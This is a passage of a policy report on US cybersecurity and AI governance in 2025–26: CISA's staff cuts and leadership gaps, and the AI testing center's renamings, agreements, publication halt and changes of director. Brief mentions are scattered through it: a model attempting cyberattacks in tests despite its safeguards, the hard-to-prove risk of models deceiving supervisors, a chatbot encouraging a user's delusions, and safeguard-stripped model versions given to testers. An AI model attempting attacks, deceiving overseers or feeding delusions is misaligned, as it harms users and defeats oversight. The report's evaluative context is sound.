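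A CISA official said that the agency's experts were ready to give election guidance if asked, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). In 2026 acting director Nick Andersen said that CISA still regarded election security as part of critical infrastructure and that state and local governments could use its resources. But the agency's new programme for helping infrastructure operators keep running during an attack had no specific measures for elections, even with the midterms approaching, according to AFCEA's *CISA To Reinstate 329 Positions*. Election offices could apparently still ask CISA for general help, but its election specialists had gone. They would have spent the $39.6 million that Congress set aside for election security in April 2026.

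### The administration's case that CISA had strayed

DHS explained the October layoffs by saying that CISA had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering" under President Biden. Assistant Secretary Tricia McLaughlin said the layoffs were part of getting the agency "back on mission", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). Republicans saw CISA's earlier work with social media companies on elections and the pandemic as government suppression of lawful speech. Senator Josh Hawley called terms such as "perception management" and "information integrity" euphemisms for censorship, according to his office's *Hawley Secures Pledge from Trump Nominee* (2025).

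The case for shrinking CISA has some merit. Congress created the agency to protect networks and infrastructure, and many people who value that work would not want the same agency to have a say in what citizens may post online. CISA had also grown quickly. Axios reported that it added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, though this figure probably includes replacements for people who had left. An incoming administration could reasonably ask whether it needed all of them. The October layoffs also spared the cybersecurity division, which is consistent with DHS's stated aim.

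However, the argument about CISA's core task explains only a small part of the loss. The 17 election security employees on leave were less than 2% of the roughly 1,000 people who had gone by mid-2025. The cybersecurity division, whose work nobody described as a distraction, lost more than ten times as many. The layoffs in stakeholder engagement also weaken the administration's argument, because keeping in touch with outside organisations is one of CISA's statutory tasks. A plan to return the agency to its core task would have offered buyouts in the units it meant to close and tried to keep the incident responders.

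President Trump's resentment of CISA may also have contributed to the staff losses. An anonymous source told Axios that he still associated the agency with its first director, Christopher Krebs, and Krebs's statements about the security of the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearances and ordered a review of everything CISA had done in the previous six years. His motives are hard to establish from outside, but if resentment did contribute, another dispute could lead to further losses.

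### An illustration: staffing a desk day and night

A service that answers at any hour loses capacity in steps. The following numbers are invented, and CISA's own rota may work differently.

Staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. A team of 20 can therefore keep four people on duty at all times. One might answer calls, another assess reports, a third contact other possible victims and a fourth support the organisation under attack.

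Now suppose a third of the team leaves and 13 people remain. Ten of them can fully cover two seats, and the other three can cover one more for about 60% of the week. Losing about a third of its people has halved the number of seats the team can fully cover.

The manager could try to staff three seats around the clock. This takes 504 hours a week, or nearly 39 from each of the 13 people, which seems possible only when nobody is ill or on holiday. Alternatively, the manager could staff the third seat only in the daytime, but then an engineer who calls at 2 a.m. on a Saturday would find two people doing the work of four. Restoring the third seat would take two recruits, who would first have to learn the job.

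### Two years without a confirmed director

Easterly left in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, and the Senate has not confirmed a director since. Bridget Bean, the executive director, publicly defended the agency during the buyouts, saying it had "the right team in place". Gottumukkala, previously chief information officer at South Dakota's technology bureau, joined as deputy director that spring and became acting director. He lost that post in February 2026 after what Greig describes as a series of scandals.

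Andersen, who replaced him, had led the Energy Department's cybersecurity and emergency response office during Trump's first term, but had joined CISA only on 2 September 2025, according to CISA. Companies that had worked with Easterly's team therefore had to get to know new leaders repeatedly in about a year.

In March 2025 the president nominated Sean Plankey, who had worked at CISA, the Energy Department and US Cyber Command, to lead CISA. In April Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, placed a hold on the nomination. A hold is a senator's notice that he or she will object to a quick vote. Senate leaders can get round it, but doing so takes floor time, so a hold on a less prominent post can last for months. Wyden wanted CISA to release an unclassified report on security weaknesses in US telephone networks, according to his office's *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee*. He had no particular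 complaint about Plankey.

Plankey told senators in July 2025 that he would "restore CISA to its congressional authorities" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Nominee Pushes Cyber Law Renewal, Ducks Election Questions*, 2025). The committee sent his nomination to the full Senate (Nextgov/FCW, *Senate panel advances CISA director nominee to full Senate floor vote*, 2025). Three Republican senators objected, and the nomination failed, according to MeriTalk. Trump nominated him again in January 2026 (ASIS International, *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes*), and Plankey withdrew later that year.

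Congress required the Senate to confirm CISA's director as a check on the president. In this case the Senate had not confirmed anyone, and the administration ran the agency through acting directors without Senate approval. Some employees hoped that a confirmed director would stand up to the White House and DHS, though one official told Cybersecurity Dive that Plankey might not be able to undo what had already happened. That doubt seems justified, since the president can dismiss a confirmed director at any time, as he did Krebs.

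In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analytics company that works for the government. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised to find out where the cuts had left gaps and report to the committee (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He did not agree that CISA necessarily needed a larger budget, but said he would ask for one if his analysis supported it.

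He gave few details beyond this (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). When Senator Elissa Slotkin asked whether he supported the loss of 1,000 people and $385 million, he said he could not comment because he was "not inside today" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). Slotkin's dollar figure matches the cut requested for 2027, which Congress had not approved. The staff losses had been public for more than a year, although a nominee from outside cannot know everything about the agency.

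LoSapio also declined to say who won the 2020 election and denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators had reason to ask about the election because Krebs lost the same job for making a factual statement about it. Wyden and a Republican, Thom Tillis, then planned holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so if LoSapio does not get a vote in December, CISA will probably start a third year under an acting director.

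### Hiring again

The administration changed course on staffing in 2026. Gottumukkala had already announced a new hiring strategy in a memo that gave no target, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 23 March Andersen told staff that DHS had approved 329 "mission critical hires", and he relaxed limits on flexible working hours, Doubleday reported in *CISA eyes plan for more than 300 new hires*. Some of the recruits were to go to the regional offices. In June Andersen expected about 180 job offers to go out by the end of the month, MeriTalk reported.

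By 9 September about 250 people had tentative offers but were still waiting for a start date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had found candidates for about three-quarters of the jobs more than five months after DHS approved the list. Earlier staff losses may have contributed to the delay. Andersen's hiring priorities included the overworked support offices that handle security clearances, which many new employees need to do their jobs.

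If all 250 started and nobody else left, CISA would have roughly 2,500 employees, about 800 fewer than in January 2025. According to MeriTalk, Mullin told a House hearing in June that he wanted to recruit about 600 people over 12 months or longer, but only after the Senate had confirmed a director. This would bring the agency to about 2,800 employees, but further delay in confirming LoSapio could hold up much of the rebuilding.

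Critics have pointed out that the administration planned to hire while asking Congress to eliminate nearly 900 positions in 2027. Most of those positions were already empty, but an applicant comparing CISA with a private employer would still notice the proposed cut. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable". People who join in 2026 will also be on probation for at least a year, and probationary employees were the first group the administration dismissed in 2025.

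Congress still doesn't know exactly what CISA lost. In August 2026, five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. In their letter, published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), they asked how CISA's size, jobs, locations and contractor numbers had changed over five years, and whether it was hiring people with the skills it had lost. The GAO confirmed that it had received the request but had not yet decided whether to investigate.

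## The AI center's changing name, task and leadership

CISA lost a third of its staff but kept its name and legal duties. The AI center had no statute to protect it. Since early 2025 it has had several leaders, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, rewritten its tasks and restricted what it publishes. The center's specialists appear to have kept testing models throughout these changes. Companies that gave them confidential material have had more reason to ask who else in the government would see it, and for what purpose.

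### Early 2025: no director and a threat to the staff

Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in early February 2025, about a year after her appointment. She had overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The agreements were less than six months old when she left.

Two weeks later, her former staff were at risk of losing their jobs. Most were still on probation, and Fortune (2025) warned that that month's mass firing of probationary employees might end the institute. The institute survived, but that winter OpenAI and Anthropic could not know whether the unit holding their test results would still exist by the summer, or who would get its files if it closed.

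### The June 2025 statement, item by item

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. The Department of Commerce statement gave CAISI six tasks. The old institute's priorities are harder to establish because no law listed them. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that in March 2024 Kelly had emphasised reducing the risks of AI models and watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI-generated content so that people can distinguish it from authentic content. The institute also worked with allied governments.

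| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Before and after release | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Kept, still voluntary |
| Standards and guidelines | Yes | Kept, with an emphasis on security |
| Testing with other agencies | Yes, including CISA | Kept, with defence, energy and intelligence bodies among the partners |
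| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | Absent |
| Dealings with other countries | Cooperation with allies | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of international standards |
| Foreign AI models | No prominent task | Added: their abilities, their spread, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |

The focus on "demonstrable risks" probably narrowed the testing. A laboratory can show that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to show that a future model might deceive the people supervising it. The words "such as" leave the center some room to study other dangers, but a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, which Raunak and Cihon would count as an AI incident, does not clearly fit anything on the new list.

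Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This makes more sense as a criticism of President Biden's AI policy in general than of the institute, which could not regulate anyone and needed developers' consent for early access to their models. Lutnick may also have wanted to assure companies that the people testing their models would not become their regulators.

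Observers disagreed about how much had changed. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

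Carson was more accurate about the testing. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, cites two people familiar with the center's work who said it was testing models as it always had. Carvao's reading better fits the center's new interest in foreign competitors, although some of the old cooperation continued in that work too. In July 2026 the center and its British counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

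The June 2025 statement gave American developers that had already shared unreleased models little reason to regret it. The center, which held their test results, was now supposed to be their "primary point of contact" in the government and to defend them against foreign rules. But the statement also named the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, as one of the center's regular collaborators. Companies that had agreed to safety tests in 2024 had not necessarily expected the testers to work closely with officials who could restrict their sales abroad.

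### The Action Plan and the agreements of May 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the center the more specific task of studying leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points", and publishing evaluations "as appropriate". This description comes from a passage that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna (2026)). The center published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026.

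By 5 May 2026, the center had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions, and had reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined other large AI companies in signing up to help the institute with its guidelines in 2024, Fortune noted.

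Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements were a smaller change for the center, which had been doing pre-release testing of models since 2024.

The announcement does not include the old or new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic gained or lost protection in the renegotiation. Either company could have refused, because the agreements are voluntary, but it is awkward to refuse a department that also controls exports.

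The material companies share can be very sensitive. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, to let testers find out what the models can do. A thief could use such a version for attacks that the public version's safeguards would block. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback.

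Other agencies have good reason to be involved, since much of the government's expertise on weapons and hacking lies outside NIST. But a company that trusts the center must then also trust every agency whose staff the center invites. Whoever runs the center, federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but it does less to limit sharing within the government.

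By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and later to the center's general site, and that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The center seems to have kept the agreements themselves, because Transformer still listed managing them among the center's responsibilities in July. The three companies had lost only the official page they could have shown customers as evidence of government testing.

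### Who tests the models, and who sees the results

While the center was signing up more companies, the administration was split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models, according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. One person described the contest between the Commerce Department and national security aides as a "knife fight".

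President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave much of the new work to bodies other than the AI center. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, to two White House officials (Budd (2026)), the order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. They were also to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". CISA received this demanding new task a little over a year after its largest staff losses.

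The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. In 2024, OpenAI received the institute's findings on its o1 model before releasing it. Under the new process, a company could submit a model and never see the government's full assessment. The order calls for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

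A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on its model evaluations while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the article, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test models internally and work with other agencies.

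The worry has some basis, because a public ranking of models by hacking skill could help a criminal choose one. But a report can leave out dangerous details, and defenders also want to know what the models can do. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may have contributed to the halt as much as security concerns did. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

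The halt spared companies with models under test from public reports of those models' weaknesses. But the companies could no longer cite an independent government report if their tests went well, and other developers lost a way to learn about weaknesses their own models might share.

### Congress asks questions, and some reports appear

Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd agreed that the NSA should be involved, but argued that open findings benefit the whole research community and asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. On 13 August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the deleted announcement and the departure of two directors. He also complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the center was supposed to study under the administration's own plan. The words "as appropriate"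 in the plan arguably permitted the omission.

The halt was never complete. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. According to Khanna, that assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. NIST's news list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

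NIST announced that by early December the center had added a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do something, and was inviting comments until 22 February 2027. The center had also published guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test models.

The center seems to have stopped publishing mainly its assessments of American models. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November reported that it had "stopped publishing its research", but the model assessments that NIST has listed since June concern Chinese models. Concern about misuse can hardly explain that difference by itself, because anyone can download those Chinese models, while American companies keep most of their best models on their own servers. The administration may also have wanted to protect American developers' secrets or avoid publicising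 weaknesses in their models. The developers might welcome either, but their customers have less information about the models they are most likely to use.

The rules of the wider testing framework are also hard to find out. In a letter released in August (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators asked the administration to explain how, and by what standards, it limits access to advanced models, so that companies could understand "the rules of the road". The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A company deciding whether to submit a model therefore has to rely largely on what officials tell it in private.

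### Anthropic's tests and the export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable, because of their hacking abilities. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the department lifted the controls after about two weeks. The same department both tested Anthropic's models in confidence and forced the company to take them offline.

The center had little to do with the decision, which came out of a struggle for influence among senior officials, advisers and business leaders, and its evaluations apparently made little difference. According to Transformer, the center's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline.

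Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because publication had been halted, outsiders had only Anthropic's statement to rely on.

There is no public evidence that officials used Anthropic's confidential test material against it, and Transformer's account makes it less likely that they did. This is somewhat reassuring for other developers. But cooperating with the center seems to have protected Anthropic less than it might have hoped. If Anthropic described the tests correctly, a good result from the government's own specialists did not protect the company from the government.

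### Three leaders in four months

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already affected the center's leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he was out within days. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology.

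Accounts differ on who removed Burns and why. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in four days after he started, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that he lost the job after the White House realised that he had worked for the company. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who said the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still in the hiring process.

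The versions conflict less than they seem to, because the Commerce Department makes the appointment and could truthfully say that it had changed its mind even if the White House had told it to. The department gave no reason of its own, and hostility to Anthropic would explain the timing. But the people who hired Burns must have known where he had worked, so a late objection from someone senior is more plausible than a sudden discovery of it.

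Anthropic's rivals might have been uneasy about showing unreleased models to someone who had just left a competitor, although the department did not mention this concern. Anthropic had reason to worry that ties to the company now counted against people, and perhaps against its models too.

The department replaced Burns with Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. But when the department announced it in April, its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the published statement did not mention a short term. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had forced Fall out as well. The department confirmed only that he had resigned.

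NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the center's acting director. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in at NIST only three weeks earlier and still had to run the rest of the agency. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November, according to ABC News.

A company that signed an agreement under Kelly in 2024 saw the center pass to Burns, Fall and Raman between April and July 2026. To find out who had access to its files, or whether an old promise still held, it had to ask someone new each time. The technical staff could provide some continuity. In July the center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a well-known former OpenAI researcher, and Transformer wrote that many people considered the center's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington. But ABC News reported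 that the center has also lost staff, and a specialist cannot promise a company what the next director will do.

### A third name

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST last updated its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. The center took its current name, CAISSI, that autumn.

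This renaming changed much less than the first. The center's web page repeats the six tasks in Lutnick's June 2025 statement word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the name of one of NIST's laboratories.

The companies' agreements presumably continue, since the center is still the same part of NIST. The new name is mainly an inconvenience. Someone with an old contact for the AI Safety Institute has to work out that CAISSI is the same unit, and could easily assume it deals only with machines far more capable than people.

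### Reporting to the White House

The more important change that autumn was not publicly announced. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers.

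Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the AI industry, and that politics could affect decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such roles. The halt in publication makes the concern more serious because outsiders cannot compare the testers' findings with what the White House chose to tell people.

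Supporters argue that closer ties to the White House could make the center more prominent. The export controls on Anthropic lend this argument some support. The center had the technical knowledge and apparently tested the model, but people closer to the president made the decision. They might have listened to the center's specialists if the specialists had worked directly with the White House.

Such closeness appears to work well in Britain. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government than the American center. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models, while their safety documents for those models list none found by the American center. The British institute's much larger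 budget explains some of this difference, although a loan has raised the American center's budget to about $15 million this year. The American center may also have reported weaknesses that the companies chose not to publish.

However, Leung's two roles are public, so a company can consider them before it shares anything with the British institute. Under an informal arrangement, a company may not know which White House officials can ask for its test results or whether they can overrule the testers. It also cannot easily tell whether its information might be used in a dispute over something else, such as a military contract. A company that signed an agreement with a measurement laboratory did not clearly agree to any of this.

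The White House has not been a stable place to report to, either. David Sacks, the president's main AI adviser, left his post early in 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, helped reopen communication with Anthropic during its dispute with the government. She then coordinated AI policy across the departments but has since left that job too, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

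## Contracts, committees, shutdowns and expiring laws

The White House could redirect the AI center because no law specified its work. A law does specify CISA's work, but the agency delivers much of its help through contracts, committees, annual funding and temporary statutes. These end on a set date or when one official decides to end them. Since January 2025, six of these arrangements have stopped or come within hours of stopping, and in some cases the people relying on them had a day's notice or less.

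### The vulnerability catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. A shared number lets a researcher and a water utility know they are discussing the same flaw, and the utility can use it to scan for the flaw and find the right fix. A public warning about a flaw in the utility's AI agent would normally include a CVE number. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, runs the CVE Program, and CISA pays for it.

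On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that this funding would run out the next day. MITRE would stop adding flaws to the catalogue, though the website would stay up, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Yosry Barsoum, the MITRE vice-president who gave the warning, expected damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure.

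CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reports that the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, so CISA did not need a new agreement. CISA called the programme a priority, which makes it harder to understand why it waited until the last evening. The expiry date was in public federal contract records, but after 25 years most users presumably took renewal for granted.

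The scare led some people long active in the programme to look for another home for the catalogue. On the Wednesday, they announced a nonprofit called the CVE Foundation, which they had prepared in case government support failed, Government Technology reported. They wanted the catalogue to be independent and have a secure future.

CISA kept the CVE programme and appears to have made its funding more secure. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, March 2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry. The programme's board had heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Unnamed sources also told CSO Online that the programme seemed to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. If they are right, an official is much less likely to let the funding lapse by mistake.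 But the money presumably still comes from CISA's annual appropriation, so Congress could cut it, and the catalogue still depends on one agency.

### The center for states and cities

The federal government more slowly withdrew support from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), the main source of cybersecurity help for state and local governments. MS-ISAC shares warnings among them and provides security services, which matter most to places that cannot afford a commercial supplier. DHS subsidised it for 21 years through a cooperative agreement, a form of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. Tens of thousands of jurisdictions used MS-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

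On 6 March 2025 the government cancelled its funding for ten categories of the center's work, a cut of $10 million according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* explains that the nonprofit that runs the center then paid for the affected services itself and warned members that the services would end on 30 September unless it started charging fees. Members had time to prepare only because the nonprofit could afford to cover the gap for almost seven months.

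The rest of the federal money ended on 30 September. In a notice published the day before, CISA (2025) called this the agreement's "planned end" and said the change would strengthen accountability and "empower" state and local partners. The agreement had an end date, but the administration also chose not to continue a two-decade-old arrangement.

CISA offered state and local governments grants, free tools and advice instead. The grants were much larger than the cut. *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts*, Gottumukkala's (2026) testimony to Congress, reports that DHS invited applications in 2025 for $91.7 million for states and territories and $12.1 million for tribal governments. A state could use the money for protection that the center never offered. However, a grant mainly helps the government that receives it, whereas a shared center can warn one town about an attack that has just hit another.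 These warnings work best when almost every town is a member, and the towns that relied on free membership are the least likely to pay for it.

The federal government shut down on 1 October, the day after the center's federal funding ended, and CISA sent most of its staff home. State and local governments then could not get much help from the agency that was meant to make up for the lost support.

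### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had no notice. The board, which President Biden had ordered created, began in February 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. Its members came from government and private companies, and CISA managed and paid for it, according to MeriTalk. One of its reviews found that an intrusion into government accounts had been preventable, and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

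The Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board on or just after its first day in office. A memo from the acting Secretary of Homeland Security immediately ended memberships of several advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US telecommunications networks. The board never finished, so other telephone companies lost an independent account of how the hackers got in, and any company that had already given evidence would have gained little from doing so. The government has also been slow to publish such findings by other routes, which is why Senator Wyden put a hold on Plankey's nomination.

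A new president's reasonable wish for different advisers does not really explain why the board's investigation stopped. The order that set up the board allows for new members, so the administration could have replaced the old ones and let the new ones complete the work. Lawfare noted that the administration had kept this order while repealing others on cybersecurity, which suggested that the board might return. On 30 May 2025, four Democratic senators asked DHS to revive it, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). There is no public sign that the administration has appointed anyone since.

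### The council that kept meetings private

US law generally requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings and hold them in public, but a power company will not describe an unrepaired weakness at a public meeting. DHS therefore created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 and exempted it from the rule. Through its councils, officials from CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies could discuss attacks and vulnerabilities with companies that run water, power, internet and telephone services.

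CISA's archived page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* records that DHS terminated the council in a notice of 12 March 2025, three weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy. CISA had no replacement ready and, according to *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, was still working out how to keep some form of coordination going. Officials could still speak to companies one at a time. But a joint meeting that produced advice for the government might now fall under the open-meetings law, so company lawyers had reason to recommend saying less.

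On 30 June 2026, more than 15 months later, CISA announced a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows for four types of council, representing a sector, several sectors, a region or an industry, according to *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) from WaterISAC, the water utilities' information-sharing center.

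Acting director Nick Andersen has made a fair argument for the new design. He said the old councils brought similar companies together but were less suited to problems that cross sectors. The information technology council had become the "everything council", as officials urged data center operators, undersea cable companies and others to join it. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's regional directors can form local groups, which might suit a small-town utility better than a national committee in Washington.

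But CISA could have kept CIPAC open while it designed something better. In September 2026 it was still reviewing applications from industry groups to bring their existing councils into the new system, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). By then, many companies had gone a year and a half without the old protected forum and didn't yet know what they could do in the new one.

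DHS set up the new system, ANCHOR-CI, through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). It ended CIPAC with the same kind of notice, so a future secretary could presumably close ANCHOR-CI just as quickly.

### The funding lapses

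Most CISA staff must stop work when their appropriation runs out. It ran out three times in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026). The first lapse affected the whole government. The third affected only DHS and arose from the dispute over immigration enforcement that also delayed CISA's 2026 budget.

| Funding lapse | Length | CISA staff kept at work under the plan |
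|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | 43 days | Fewer than 900 of 2,540 (about 35%) |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | 3 days | Same plan |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 76 days | 888 of 2,341 (38%) |

CISA went without an appropriation for a total of 122 days, more than half of the first seven months of the fiscal year. Congress and the president have to agree on a funding law, so these lapses were not the administration's decision alone. DHS also had lapses of 16 days in 2013 and 34 days in 2018–19, under presidents of both parties.

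The DHS plan for the first lapse implies that CISA would keep about 35% of its staff and send home about 65%. Some reports wrongly gave 35% as the share sent home. CyberScoop's *Two-thirds of CISA personnel could be sent home under shutdown* gave the right proportions, and Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Raids to Continue as Shutdown Threatens Cyber, FEMA* gave the headcount of 2,540. That headcount dates from 31 May 2025, so it also supports the higher of the two estimates of CISA's size after the spring buyouts. During the third lapse, CISA testified that it had sent home roughly 60% of its staff, close to what the plan implied.

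DHS as a whole planned to send home only 8.4% of its employees. The difference comes mainly from the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars agencies from working without an appropriation unless an exception applies. One exception covers emergencies that threaten life or property. Border agents and other law enforcement officers usually qualify, but much of CISA's work aims to prevent future emergencies. DHS's *Procedures Relating to a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025) requires a risk to be "real, not hypothetical or speculative" and too imminent to allow delay.

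The water utility's call at 2 a.m. would easily pass this test because a stranger has access to the pumps. CISA planned to keep its round-the-clock operations center open, respond to imminent threats and share urgent information about incidents and vulnerabilities. A researcher who had found a flaw in the same AI agent before anyone exploited it would have a weaker case for getting help from the remaining staff. Gottumukkala told Congress that preventive work was harder to connect to an imminent threat, and he expected delays in security assessments, training, exercises and even incident response.

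Furloughed CISA employees are not allowed to work, even as volunteers, and doing so may break the law. An engineer who knows only one adviser at CISA therefore can't get his help if he has been furloughed. CISA can recall staff for an emergency, but only after someone there decides that the incident is serious enough.

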